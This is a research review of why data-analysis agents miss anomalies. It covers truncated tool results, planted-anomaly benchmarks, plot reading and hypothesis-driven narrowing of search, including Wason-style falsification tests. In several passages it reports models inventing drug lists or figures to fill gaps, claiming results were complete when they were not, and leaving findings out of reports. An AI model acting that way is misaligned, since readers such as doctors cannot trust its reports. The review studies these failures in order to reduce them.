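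In *Hunt Instead of Wait*, Liu and colleagues found direct evidence that cut output does harm. Agents in their benchmark, DDR-Bench, explored hospital records among other data, and `LIMIT` in the SQL left some patients' medication lists incomplete. Models inferred further drugs from the diagnosis and from common combinations of treatments, instead of reporting only the drugs they had seen or running the query again without the limit.

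The researchers found these cases while checking 1,850 reported insights for true statements that the model could not have derived from the data it had seen. In the hospital records, five of ten models made no such statements, and the rate for the others was between 2.4% and 9.1%. The researchers give no separate figure for the medication lists, and the inferred drugs had no effect on the benchmark scores. Still, a doctor reading the report could not tell a recorded drug from a guessed one without checking the query results. An inferred list will also tend to contain the usual drugs for a condition, so if the anomaly is an unusual prescription, the guess replaces it with a normal one.

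Models sometimes invent data to fill larger gaps too. *SilentProbe* (2026) looked at services that return zero rows, without an error, when a query uses a term they don't recognise. The agent retried in 11 of the 94 runs that ended with no rows, and never recovered the data. Most answers included some caution, but 12% contained an invented figure.

*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) reports the closest test of a capped database result. The test began with a real research assistant for a historical archive in New York. Its date search returned at most 20 documents, and the output opened with "Found 20 document(s)". The archive held 4,772 matches for 1920, but the code that wrote the message had no access to that total.

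Jeffries gave three recent models the same 20 entries under two headings. One was the original, and the other said that these were the first 20 of 4,772, that the remaining 4,752 were not listed and that the page was not exhaustive. Across eight such searches, with 120 answers for each heading, the share of answers that made an unsupported claim about completeness fell from 62% with the original heading to 0% with the other. An answer could safely say that the search had returned 20 documents, but not that the archive contained 20.

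The clearer wording also included instructions on how to handle the missing entries, so its effect is due to the whole message, not the total alone. Because the models could not search again, the experiment shows that a good notice prevents a false claim of completeness, but it does not show that the notice leads an agent to find what is missing.

It also shows that a second model may miss the error because it reads the same misleading text as the agent. Jeffries wrote ten false answers claiming that the listed documents were the complete set, and asked three models to check each one against the tool output. All three models accepted all ten answers when the tool output had its original wording, and rejected all ten when the wording was clearer.

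### Better ways to deliver a long result

Cutting output by whole rows is the simplest improvement, and some tools already do it. Google's code for querying performance traces with a model returns at most 100 complete rows, labels the result as partial and includes a suggestion to use aggregate queries. The library described in ToolRegistry's *result management* shortens JSON while keeping it valid, but cuts it as ordinary text if it is still too long. Keeping rows whole prevents the broken text that Sehgal and colleagues found, but an anomaly is just as likely to be in the missing part.

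Stating the total number of matching rows lets the agent work out what it can safely conclude from a cut result. According to Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, a claim about the full result is certain only if it holds for every table that contains the returned rows and fits the other known facts, such as the total. Suppose a query matches 343 accounts and the tool returns 100 of them, 12 of which are in Ohio. The full result then contains at least 12 Ohio accounts and at most 255, since any of the 243 accounts not returned could also be in Ohio. If the tool doesn't give the total, the agent can't set an upper limit. The largest value among the 100 rows is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

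The same rule applies to anomalies. If none of the 100 accounts looks odd, the agent can't conclude that none of the 343 does until it has run a query that covers all of them.

The tool has to report these facts because the model can't reconstruct them. The SQL tool in *ReToolSQL* (2026) returns up to 100 rows, with a row count and a flag that records whether it cut anything. A second tool profiles columns by giving their value ranges and most frequent values. A flag from the harness isn't always enough, because the data may already be incomplete when it arrives. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of 15 scientific tools, found that most problems came from services, or the code around them, that returned valid but partial results.

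Saving the full table and showing the model a sample preserves all the data and keeps the prompt short, but the agent must go back to the stored data to see the rest. Google's *Advanced tool interception for RMI ADK agents* describes this design for SQL results, with the total row count next to the sample. Sehgal and colleagues built a paging system for their repaired harness, but every result fitted on the first page, so they never learned whether the agent would ask for a second. Petrova and Fan's results suggest that many agents won't, whereas the newest models in Zhao's experiment did ask for more when a count showed that there was exactly one more record.

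For stored results, the chemistry experiment suggests telling the agent which file to trust and showing the full result whenever it fits. A database agent might also need an instruction to run its calculations on the stored table instead of the sample. None of these studies tested that instruction or compared these ways of delivering results on the same SQL tables with a known anomaly in the part the model doesn't see.

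## Tests that hide an anomaly and see whether the agent reports it

A model may not notice an anomalous row even if the harness delivers every row. Unlike in the three omissions described earlier, the agent has the evidence, so this failure limits what improving delivery can achieve. Researchers measure it by planting an anomaly in data the agent will see and checking whether the agent mentions it.

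### An artefact in an ordinary plot

In July 2026, the data-science software company Posit published bluffbench2, the test closest to everyday analysis. Each session looks like routine work. The agent can run R code and has general instructions to be correct and communicate clearly. The user begins with a few unrelated requests, such as loading a file or summarising a column. Like real harnesses, the test harness adds clutter, such as a reminder that the to-do list is empty.

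The user then asks for a plot of data that contain an artefact, a pattern caused by a fault in collecting or processing the data. For example, a sensor may have stuck on one reading, a bad join may have matched the wrong records, or two columns may have been swapped. In one case, a scatterplot of patient data looks normal except for a few points in a perfectly straight line. One study site's cholesterol values are imputed, meaning estimated rather than measured, and a careful analyst would remove them.

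The agent earns a full point if it mentions the artefact when it presents the plot. If it doesn't, the user asks something like "what do you see in the plot?", and the agent earns half a point if it mentions the artefact then. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had the top score, 16%. If the score is the average number of points per session, each of these models mentioned the artefact in at most 32% of sessions, which would be the case if every mention earned only half a point.

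The 16% score depends heavily on how faint the designers made the artefacts, so it doesn't show what share of faults agents catch in real data. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently reported the cluster of points in an earlier version of one scatterplot, where the cluster was slightly denser. Posit expects only an attentive data analyst to do well on the final version.

### Failing to see or failing to mention

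Posit concludes that the models' vision isn't good enough to pick out these artefacts, rather than that they see the faults and don't report them. It bases this on the fact that models reliably mention artefacts that are even slightly more obvious. So the agents are willing to report a problem when a session is otherwise going smoothly, and they get credit for it in the grading. But a model could still detect a faint oddity and judge it too minor to mention, which would produce the same result.

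The half-point rule is better evidence for Posit's reading. A model that had noticed the artefact but said nothing would have a good reason to mention it when the user asked what the plot showed. Scores stayed low even with this second chance, so models had probably noticed the artefact and not reported it in only a minority of the failures. A stricter test would be to ask the model about the artefact directly, for instance whether any points lie exactly on a line.

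Posit also found that models sometimes added a fitted trend line without being asked, and were then much less likely to notice the artefact. The line may cover the artefact, especially when the artefact is itself a row of points on a line. Or the model may have already assumed a straight-line relationship and looked at the plot only to confirm it, which would be a small case of deductive querying. Models also chose when to add a line, so they may have tended to add one to the plots with the hardest artefacts. Drawing the same plots with and without a line would help to separate these explanations.

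An agent that reads plots poorly could still find many of these faults by calculation. A stuck sensor repeats one reading, so a list of the most frequent values in the column might expose it. Points imputed from a straight line lie exactly on that line, which real measurements almost never do. But an agent that sees nothing odd in the plot has no particular reason to run such checks, so it would have to run them routinely.

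### Expectations and the first bluffbench

The first bluffbench, described in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (Couch and Altman, 2025), tested whether models report what a plot shows when it contradicts their expectations. Couch and Altman secretly altered well-known datasets. In `mtcars`, a standard table of car models, they subtracted each car's horsepower from the highest value in the column. This reversed every relationship that involved horsepower, so fuel efficiency now rose with horsepower. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all plotted the altered data and reported that efficiency fell as horsepower rose.

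The models scored around 10% or less on altered classics like this one, and 50–65% on invented datasets whose column names suggested a relationship that wasn't there. In one of the invented datasets, study hours had almost no overall link to exam scores, but a cluster of students who studied for 20 to 25 hours a week had very high marks.

Couch reports that telling the models to look at the plot and set aside prior knowledge made little difference. *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere* (Altman and Couch, 2026) then tested whether the models could read plots. With neutral labels such as x and y, three models scored between 85% and 100%. The researchers also had a second copy of the model describe each plot while ignoring its labels, and pass the description to the main model. The descriptions were fairly accurate, but the main model usually doubted or ignored them. Asking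 the model to write itself a memo about the visual features raised the score to 92% on the invented datasets but didn't help with the altered classic datasets.

Most of the improvement came from newer models rather than from prompting. *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* (Couch and Altman, 2026) reports that the best score on the altered classics rose from 33% in December 2025 to 73% in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 achieved the 73% score, and most of its remaining failures came from samples in which a safety filter had passed the request to an older model. The test was public by then, so newer models might have learned it during training. But the same kind of trick also mostly failed to fool them when Posit tried it in new, more realistic sessions, which makes memorisation a less likely explanation.

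In January the researchers blamed the models' expectations and ruled out poor vision, but in July they blamed poor vision. Both explanations could be right, because the tests differ. A reversed trend fills the plot, so when a model misreports it, expectation must be overriding the visual evidence. A few imputed points are easy to miss and don't contradict any strong expectation. This difference could explain why Fable 5 scored 73% on the altered classics but only 16% on bluffbench2. Scores on the first test rose quickly, so models released since July may already do better on the second.

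### Errors in a table that the model can read in full

Plots are only one place where an agent can overlook a fault. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, planted errors in real tables and asked questions that a careless calculation would get wrong, such as the average taxi fare per mile. They used five types of error:

- missing values
- bad values, such as −1 or 9999 as a placeholder
- outliers, such as a resting heart rate of 220
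- inconsistent formats, such as "22 lbs" and "weight = 22"
- contradictions between cells, such as a trip that ends before it starts

No table had errors in more than 10% of its rows. The prompt contained the whole table and told the model to look out for all five types. These are the percentages of correct answers for three of the models when they could run Python:

| Model | No errors | Missing | Bad values | Outliers | Formats | Contradictions |
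|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98 | 38 | 42 | 60 | 74 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85 | 74 | 55 | 65 | 74 | 45 |
| o4-mini | 100 | 51 | 55 | 83 | 79 | 41 |

All three models did worst on contradictions, which resemble conditional anomalies. A placeholder of 9999 would often show up as a column's maximum, but a trip with its start and end times reversed might not affect any column statistic.

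When the models had to answer without code, their accuracy fell as tables grew, almost to zero at 16,000 tokens. At the same length in tokens, they did better on tables with more columns and fewer rows, apparently because they worked through the data row by row. With Python, accuracy hardly changed with table size. Gu and colleagues also found that code let models apply generic routines, such as dropping every incomplete row, without identifying the actual fault.

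These models are now old, and you can't tell from a wrong answer whether the model missed the error or found it and handled it badly. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*. They took tables from RADAR and asked Qwen Plus, MiniMax-M2.5 and GPT-5 Mini to list the rows with errors that could affect the answer. They then changed the positions of those rows but not their contents. A trial counted as a success only if the model listed every such row.

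| How the model read the table | Qwen Plus | MiniMax-M2.5 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, faulty rows near the start | 61% | 48% | 44% |
| Directly, faulty rows near the end | 73% | 59% | 61% |
| With Python, faulty rows near the start | 66% | 38% | 69% |
| With Python, faulty rows near the end | 73% | 43% | 72% |

When the models read the table directly, spreading the faulty rows apart also lowered the success rate, by 8 to 16 percentage points compared with keeping them together. The strict scoring exaggerates this effect, because an answer counted as a success only if it listed every faulty row. Qwen Plus produced 16 points fewer complete lists, but the average share of faulty rows it found fell only from 82% to 77%. Incomplete lists are still useful, since an analyst who learns of four bad rows will often find the fifth. When the models used Python, the effects of position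 and spacing were small enough to be due to chance.

So for models that read the table directly, order matters more when they look for faulty rows than it did in the file-finding test by Petrova and colleagues.

### Reading the same table in five orders

If position affects which errors a model finds, reading the rows in several orders should help. Zhang and colleagues built a workflow that shuffles the table five times and has the model inspect each version separately. A program merges the suspect rows into one list. An agent with Python then checks each suspect row against the original table, makes the corrections or removals it can justify, and answers the question.

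When Qwen Plus read each table five times in shuffled order, it found every relevant faulty row in 79% of tables, compared with 59% when it read them five times in the original order. Both methods used the same number of model calls, so the difference came from the shuffling. The full workflow raised the share of correct final answers by 3.8 to 18.5 percentage points over an ordinary code agent, depending on the model. The smallest gain, for GPT-5 Mini, could be due to chance. Some of the improvement came from detailed written guidance on handling errors, which added 6.4 points for Qwen Plus when the list of suspected faulty rows stayed the same.

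More readings also meant more false alarms. The experiment included 13 tables in which no error could affect the answer. In 10 of those tables, Qwen Plus still flagged at least one row across five shuffled readings. The method also requires the model to read the whole table five times. That is feasible for the experiment's tables of about 8,000 tokens, but not for the 1.6 million rows of the ACLED extract.

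Knowing where the errors were didn't guarantee a correct answer either. In a separate experiment, the researchers marked every relevant faulty cell and told the models that the marked values were wrong. Using Python, the three models answered 34–58% of questions correctly, compared with 25–47% on unmarked tables. They answered 93–98% correctly when the researchers repaired the tables. An agent that reports an anomaly may therefore still calculate a wrong total from the table that contains it.

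### A shift that column statistics didn't expose

Agents with a code tool often compute summary statistics without being told to. In *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets*, Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2025) observed this in GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They planted three systematic errors in each of three public datasets and asked the agents to clean the data to improve the performance of a fixed prediction program trained on it. The agents could submit a cleaned version, see its score and try again.

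The agents typically began with three commands from pandas, a Python library for tables. `describe()` prints summary statistics for each column, `info()` lists column types and counts of non-missing values, and `head()` prints the first few rows. The agents then ran simple checks on individual values, such as searching for negative amounts, but rarely looked at how columns related to one another.

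This was enough to find some errors within a single row. Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed that landlocked countries such as Nepal had implausibly high fish consumption, though it then multiplied the figures by an arbitrary 0.3. But no model found a very simple error in a dataset of 100,000 hotel bookings, although the agents' instructions included "strange drift in the data" as something to look for. The researchers had added ten days to the lead time (the interval between booking and arrival) of every booking for 2016.

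`describe()` doesn't reveal this error because it combines all the years. If 2016 accounted for half of the bookings, the change would raise the mean lead time by five days, and the agent would have no correct mean to compare it with. Comparing the years would expose the gap, but the agent has to choose to make that comparison in a table with 28 columns. Even then, ten extra days could reflect a real change in how early people book. Two human data scientists, given an hour for the same task, didn't improve the prediction program's score on the hotel data either.

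How the agents used their budget was also part of the problem. Three of the models used 62–85% of their tool calls to work on new versions to submit, which left little room for analysis, although GPT-4o used only 29%. When Bendinelli and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash ten times as many tokens, its improvement on the hotel data rose from 0.08% to 1.90%. Hints about which columns contained errors generally helped, but sometimes led a model to damage a column it would otherwise have left alone.

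A harness that attached whole-column statistics would have given these agents little beyond what they already had from `describe()`. It would have needed to compute the statistics separately for each year to expose the shift. A graph of lead time by year might also have helped, but the task rules didn't allow plots.

### Whether a scatterplot helps

Column statistics can't show the curve in the second set of Anscombe's quartet, but a person sees it on a graph at once. Li, Sun and Wattenberg (2025), in *Does visualization help AI understand data?*, tested whether plots also help language models. They asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe patterns, trends and features of interest in small synthetic datasets, each containing separate clusters, a parabola or one outlier. The models received the numbers alone, the numbers with a scatterplot, or the scatterplot alone. As controls, the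 researchers paired the numbers with a blank image or a misleading plot.

A correct scatterplot helped both models on all three tasks, and it generally helped more when the pattern was harder to detect. In datasets with four or five clusters, GPT-4.1 was at least 2.3 times as likely to count them correctly when it had the plot, and Claude at least 1.7 times. A blank image gave no such benefit, so the improvement came from what the plot showed. When they had only the numbers, the models often computed summary statistics such as the mean and range, which don't reveal how many clusters there are.

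Adding the numbers to the plot sometimes hurt performance. On one of the harder parabola tasks, Claude was 3.7 times as successful with the plot alone as with both. For outliers, it generally did at least as well with both as with the plot alone, perhaps because it had to identify one specific point.

The models did worst with the misleading plot. In the cluster task, it showed a single cluster, and the models mentioned the mismatch with the numbers in only 7 of 800 trials. A data-analysis agent could create the same problem by plotting a filtered or outdated version of a table.

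Li and colleagues tested models without code tools on datasets of 20 to 120 points, and chose which two variables to plot. An agent working in a database has to choose the variables itself, so a plot is a useful addition to column statistics once the agent has chosen the right columns. The bluffbench2 results suggest that agents should plot the raw points before adding a trend line, and should not rely on the image to reveal small faults.

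### Noticing an anomaly without a warning

Planting an anomaly lets researchers count what an agent misses. With a real report, nobody has a complete list of what it should have contained. But most of these tests also gave the model a reason to look for something unusual:

| Test | What the model knew |
|---|---|
| bluffbench2 | The user wanted a plot; later, in some sessions, the user asked what it showed |
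| Scatterplot experiment | The task was to describe patterns, trends and features of interest |
| RADAR | The data might contain any of five types of error |
| Listing faulty rows | The task was to find errors that could affect the answer |
| Dataset cleaning | The data contained errors that reduced a program's score |

A warning gives an agent a reason to keep searching, as the symptom reports did in the kernel-trace experiment, and a reason to report any oddity it finds. Tests with a warning therefore probably overstate what an agent exploring on its own would notice. None of these studies gave the same agent the same anomaly with and without a warning, so they don't show how large the overstatement is. The follow-up question in bluffbench2 comes closest to such a comparison, but it only directs attention to the plot and doesn't imply that anything is wrong.

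Warnings can also cause false alarms, as the 13 tables without relevant errors show. A test can't measure these false alarms if every dataset in it contains a fault. An agent that listed twenty possible problems under every plot might score well on such a test and still be useless to an analyst. RADAR includes error-free tables for comparison. Warnings don't always make agents mishandle clean data, since o4-mini with Python answered every question about these tables correctly despite the warning.

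In bluffbench2, the user requests the plot that contains the artefact. An agent exploring on its own would have to think of making that plot first. If it did so in half of its sessions and noticed the artefact in 16% of those, it would find the artefact in 8% of all sessions.

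## Experiments on whether holding a hypothesis narrows the search

An agent that already has a hypothesis to test may be less likely to make a revealing plot. Psychologists have studied this kind of narrowing in people for decades, and researchers have recently adapted their tasks for language models.

### A gorilla in the step counts

In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) describe a dataset they made up for students on a statistics course in Düsseldorf. Two files, one for men and one for women, gave the body mass index (BMI) of 1,786 people and the number of steps each took on one day. A plot of steps against BMI shows a waving gorilla.

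One group of students had to test three hypotheses: that men and women differ in their average steps, that BMI falls as steps increase among women, and that BMI rises as steps increase among men. Their instructions also asked what else they could conclude. The other group was asked only what the data showed. Nine of the 14 students without hypotheses found the gorilla, compared with 5 of the 19 with them, according to the blog post *Gorillas in the midst of data* (2021).

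Yanai and Lercher write that students without a hypothesis were almost five times more likely to find the gorilla, but their figure of 4.8 is an odds ratio. Of the students without a hypothesis, 64% found it, compared with 26% of those with one, a ratio of about 2.4. The reported P-value of 0.034 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same counts gives 0.040. If one fewer student without a hypothesis had found the gorilla, the one-sided P-value would have been 0.08.

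The odds ratio comes from 33 students, although some accounts mention 164. *Your AI can't see gorillas* (Gohel, 2025) gives 164 as the number who received the instructions, 119 with hypotheses and 45 without. If both sets of figures are right, the comparison covers 16% of the first group and 31% of the second, and the students who finished may not have been typical of either. Yanai and Lercher noticed that students with hypotheses gave up or never started more often, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

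The instructions that Gohel quotes also differed in other ways. They told the open group to "Examine the data appropriately!", which encourages plotting, and asked the other group to calculate P-values. Yanai and Lercher themselves explain the result by saying that students could test the three hypotheses without a plot, and very often did. So the experiment gives modest evidence that a list of set questions can lead people to skip a first look at the data.

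### Replies in defence of hypotheses

Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, object that nobody explores data without a hypothesis. Choosing what to measure or which statistic to compute already reflects an expectation about what matters. They compare exploration to fishing, where the choice of net affects the catch. They also think the gorilla is a poor model of a discovery, because anyone can recognise a gorilla and it has nothing to do with health, whereas a real finding often means something only to someone asking the right question. Physicists detected gravitational waves in 2015 with instruments built to look for them, because a theory had predicted them.

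Yanai and Lercher (2021), in *The data-hypothesis conversation*, answer that this stretches the word "hypothesis" to cover all background knowledge. They use it only for an idea that someone sets out to test. The gorilla was there only to show whether students had plotted the data, and the hypotheses were meant to distract them. They add that hypotheses come from earlier data, and cite an electric current in heart cells that its discoverers nicknamed "funny" because it behaved unexpectedly. One of the critics, Denis Noble, had worked on that current. In *Data bias* (2021), Felin and colleagues reply that it looked funny only because an existing model had predicted something else.

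Both arguments apply to data-analysis agents. Summary statistics are a net in Felin's sense, because a maximum catches the month with 900 events but misses the £400 refund for a letter. An agent also needs some idea of what is normal before it can recognise a value as odd. But knowing that refunds are usually spread across many staff accounts is different from setting out to test whether delays cause refunds, because the test can use up the whole query budget while the knowledge requires no queries.

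### Narrow tasks and missed findings

Students who never drew the plot could not have seen the gorilla, but a narrow task can also make people miss a pattern in a plot they are looking at. In *Jurassic Mark*, Boger, Most and Franconeri (2021) asked participants to judge the arrangement of blue crosses in a series of scatterplots. The plots also contained green circles, which twice formed a dinosaur. When each plot was shown for 2.5 seconds, 11 of 18 participants missed the dinosaur, compared with 2 of 19 who were told only to watch for anything unusual. That instruction also warned the second group that something unusual might appear, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of the task alone.

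People also miss things when they have no hypothesis. In *Reading a graph is like reading a paragraph*, Boger and Franconeri (2024) showed people simple bar graphs for 15 seconds and asked for interesting patterns. One graph showed a child who got shorter with age. Between 44% and 58% of viewers missed such an oddity when the bars that revealed it were far apart, compared with 0–32% when the bars were side by side. Having no hypothesis therefore doesn't guarantee a wide search, because the layout still affects which comparisons people make.

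Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, made a similar comparison with language models. Each of 64 short radiology texts described a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, such as free air under the diaphragm. When the prompt asked for all significant findings, four models reported the second finding almost every time. When it asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the second finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. The effect varied widely across the seven models in the full study, and one of them reliably reported the second finding even when asked about the nodule.

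A model that leaves out the second finding may be doing what the user asked. Shin replies that people in the original gorilla experiments were also doing as they were told, and that the reader misses the finding whether or not the model was following instructions. The models already had access to the finding, so they failed to report it rather than failing to search for it. The same failure could affect systems that separate the planner from the executor. If the planner asks only about delays, the executor may see an odd staff account and leave it out of its answer.

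Shin also tried an independent critic with an open-ended instruction as a remedy, and it restored every omitted finding in 24 scenarios. In a database system, such a critic would need to read the query results as well as the executor's answer, because the answer wouldn't show what the executor left out.

### Two models and the gorilla dataset

In February 2025, Gohel gave the gorilla data to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both concentrated on summary statistics. GPT-4o drew a scatterplot and reported no strong correlation. Claude reported weak negative correlations and built a dashboard that included the scatterplot. Neither model mentioned that the plotted points form a gorilla.

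When Gohel uploaded an image of the plot, GPT-4o called it an artistic pattern and Claude described curves and bands that real measurements would not form, but neither recognised a gorilla. The earlier conversation may have contributed to this failure. A commenter in the discussion thread *Are LLMs able to notice the "gorilla in the data"?* showed GPT-4o the plot in a new chat. The model described a cartoonish figure and, when asked what the figure looked like, compared it to a gorilla or monkey.

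Gohel used only the prompt without hypotheses. Both models missed the figure, but the trial doesn't test whether a hypothesis narrows a model's search. The trial is also out of date. Couch and Altman put the best score for models available in March 2025 at only 9% on the altered classic datasets in the first bluffbench, and newer models do far better.

### Wason's 2-4-6 task

A task that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960 gives a more precise way to study how people test their ideas. It works like this:

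1. The experimenter shows the participant the numbers 2, 4, 6 and explains that they fit a hidden rule.
2. The participant thinks of a possible rule, such as "even numbers that go up by two".
3. The participant proposes three more numbers, and the experimenter answers yes or no.
4. The participant goes on testing until confident enough to announce a rule. If it is wrong, the task continues.

The hidden rule is any three numbers in increasing order. A participant who suspects "even numbers that go up by two" will often try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. The answer is yes both times, so the guess seems right. But every triple that fits the guess is also in increasing order, so the answer would be yes however many such triples the participant tried. A test can separate two rules only if they predict different answers. The triple 1, 2, 3 does this, because the guess predicts no and the answer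 is yes.

Of Wason's 29 participants, 6 announced the correct rule at the first attempt and 21 found it eventually. Those who were right the first time had tried 1.79 triples that broke their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

The same thing can happen in a database. Suppose refunds at York are high every week, and the planner suspects they are high when parcels are late. If it looks only at weeks with late parcels, it will find high refunds every time. It must also check the on-time weeks to discover that lateness makes no difference.

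Tests that are expected to succeed are not always a mistake, however. In 1987 the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out that their value depends on how the guess relates to the true rule. With "increasing numbers" as the true rule, the possibilities look like this:

| Guess | Relation to the true rule | Can a triple that fits the guess refute it? | Can a triple that breaks the guess refute it? |
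|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers that go up by two | Too narrow | No | Yes: 1, 2, 3 |
| Any three different numbers | Too broad | Yes: 3, 2, 1 | No |
| Three even numbers | Partly overlapping | Yes: 6, 4, 2 | Yes: 1, 2, 3 |

If the planner's hypothesis is that refunds rose at every depot, but they rose only at York, the hypothesis is too broad. Checking another depot will reveal the error, even though the hypothesis predicts a rise there. An agent can't tell in advance whether its hypothesis is too broad or too narrow, so it needs to check both cases where the hypothesis predicts a rise and cases where it doesn't.

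### How language models play the number game

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, adapted Wason's task for language models. They tested eight models in eleven configurations, because three of the models were run both with and without a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Each configuration played 80 games, alternating between stating its current guess and testing a triple, with up to 45 tests per game. A model succeeded if it stated the correct rule at any point in the game.

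The researchers chose starting numbers that fitted several rules. The triple −9, 55, −71, for example, is all odd, has its largest number in the middle, mixes positive and negative numbers, and includes a multiple of 3. A program compared each triple the model proposed with the model's latest guess to get the ratio of triples that didn't fit the guess to triples that did.

With the ordinary instructions, that ratio was below 1 in every configuration, so they all mostly ran tests that fitted their guesses. Success ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without thinking to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Configurations that ran more opposing tests tended to succeed more often, but other factors mattered too. Turning on thinking in Qwen3-32B raised its success from 33% to 41% while the ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The other two Qwen3 models also succeeded more often with thinking on, while running a smaller share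 of opposing tests.

### Prompts for testing against a guess

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two remedies from research on people. The Think-in-Opposites prompt tells the model to pick one feature of the example, imagine a triple with the opposite feature, and test whether it still fits. The Dual-Goal prompt asks for two rules, one for triples called DAX and another for those called MED. MED triples are simply the ones that break the hidden rule, but the model now has a reason to investigate them. These are simple averages of the published results:

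| Models | Prompt | Rule found | Tests against the guess per test that fits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with thinking | Ordinary | 42% | 0.30 |
| | Think-in-Opposites | 55% | 0.46 |
| | Dual-Goal | 57% | 0.65 |
| Five without thinking | Ordinary | 19% | 0.44 |
| | Think-in-Opposites | 25% | 0.50 |
| | Dual-Goal | 13% | 0.46 |

The paper's headline improvement, from 42% to 56%, applies only to the models with thinking. Without thinking, Think-in-Opposites helped a little and Dual-Goal made results slightly worse. The researchers changed the prompt and kept the games the same, so these results are better evidence of cause and effect than the correlation across models. However, opposing tests may not have produced all of the gain, because Think-in-Opposites also includes guidance on interpreting the answers.

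The benefit also depended on the rule. Dual-Goal raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success from 6 to 14 of 15 games about positive and negative numbers, but lowered it from 13 to 8 of 15 games about odd and even numbers.

Training can partly replace the Think-in-Opposites prompt. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on tests the same models had proposed when given that prompt. After training, the models found more rules with the ordinary prompt. They also did better in a different game, where the player works out which objects switch on a machine, though not as well as when the Think-in-Opposites prompt was adapted to that game. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the smaller model's accuracy after up to five retries rose from 33% to 60%, while the larger model's gain could have been due to chance.

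### Hidden categories instead of numbers

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers in the 2-4-6 task with words, partly because the task is probably in models' training data. The player sees three items, such as a bat, a seabird and a tarsier, and has to work out the hidden category they belong to. These three are all vertebrates, but the hidden category is "animal". Every game starts with examples from a subcategory so that the player's first guess will usually be too narrow.

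Twelve models played 100 games each, with up to 20 turns per game. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, finding 75% of the categories, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 68%. The best model without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, found 41%. The smallest models did poorly even with reasoning, and GPT-5-Nano found only 12%.

Across the twelve models, those that ran a larger share of tests they expected to succeed did worse (rank correlation −0.78). Such tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's total and 66–82% of the totals for models without extended reasoning. Bertolazzi and colleagues also compared individual games, allowing for differences between models, and found that the odds of success in a game were about one-sixtieth as high when the model expected every test to succeed as when it expected none to.

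The design of the games accounts for part of this link. The researchers chose the examples to produce guesses that were too narrow, and a test that fits such a guess can never refute it. To check that the examples had worked, they had a model classify the guess at each turn. More than half of the guesses were too narrow in all but one of the models tested. Jhaveri and colleagues made no such check, so their ratio counts an opposing test as a good sign even where a confirming one would have been more useful.

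Poor guesses mattered as well as poor tests. In failed games, models more often proposed categories that only partly overlapped the right one, or focused on spelling, as in "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one guess of that kind in 92% of its failed games. Bertolazzi and colleagues didn't test any remedy.

### When the right test doesn't change the answer

Running an informative test helps only if the model uses the result. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) had seven models look for a hidden fault in simulated networks of 20 genes. The models could raise, lower or block a gene's activity and observe the effects. Because the researchers knew each network, they could calculate which experiments would separate the true fault from other explanations.

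The models chose such experiments 24.1% of the time, slightly more than the 19.2% expected from random choice. Even so, 91% of sessions included at least one, usually with many experiments left to run. Only 30% of those sessions ended with the right diagnosis. In one session, three experiments in a row contradicted the model's hypothesis about a gene. Fourteen experiments later, the model still identified that gene as the cause.

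Gogleva and colleagues gave the models complete records of earlier sessions to find out which step of the reasoning was weak. When the record came with two possible causes and the result each one predicted for every experiment, accuracy was 88–100%. Without the predictions, it fell to 51–74%. The models could find the result that decided between the causes but struggled to work out what each cause predicted. This suggests that a planner should write down what each of its explanations predicts before running a query, though the researchers did not test this remedy in live investigations.

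Models reached a correct diagnosis in 71% of sessions where they tested the faulty gene in both directions, compared with 4% where they changed it in only one direction. This may be because models that already suspected the right gene tested it more thoroughly. Running more experiments didn't help by itself. Models were right in 26% of sessions where they ran more experiments than they usually did, and in 29% of sessions where they ran fewer.

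### From number games to database queries

These games show that many models favour tests their current idea predicts will succeed, and that a prompt can change this in some of them. An agent writing SQL could have the same habit, but a query differs from a guess about three numbers. Each test in the number game returns a single yes or no. One query can return average refunds for late and on-time weeks together, which tests the planner's idea from both sides:

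```
SELECT hours_late > 0 AS late, AVG(amount) AS average_refund
FROM refunds
GROUP BY hours_late > 0;
```

If the planner instead adds `WHERE hours_late > 0`, the query leaves out the on-time parcels. The nearest equivalent of Think-in-Opposites for a database agent would therefore be an instruction to query the rows its filter excludes. Real data is also noisier than the number game, so a contrary result is easier to explain away. A few on-time weeks with high refunds, for example, might be chance.

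A larger problem is that rejecting a wrong idea does not supply a new one. A player in Wason's task knows that a rule exists and that it concerns the numbers, but an agent could test the delay hypothesis perfectly, conclude that delays don't explain the refunds at York, and still never think of staff accounts. DataSTORM's planner revises its thesis as results come in, but to do so it still needs a new idea or a result that suggests one.

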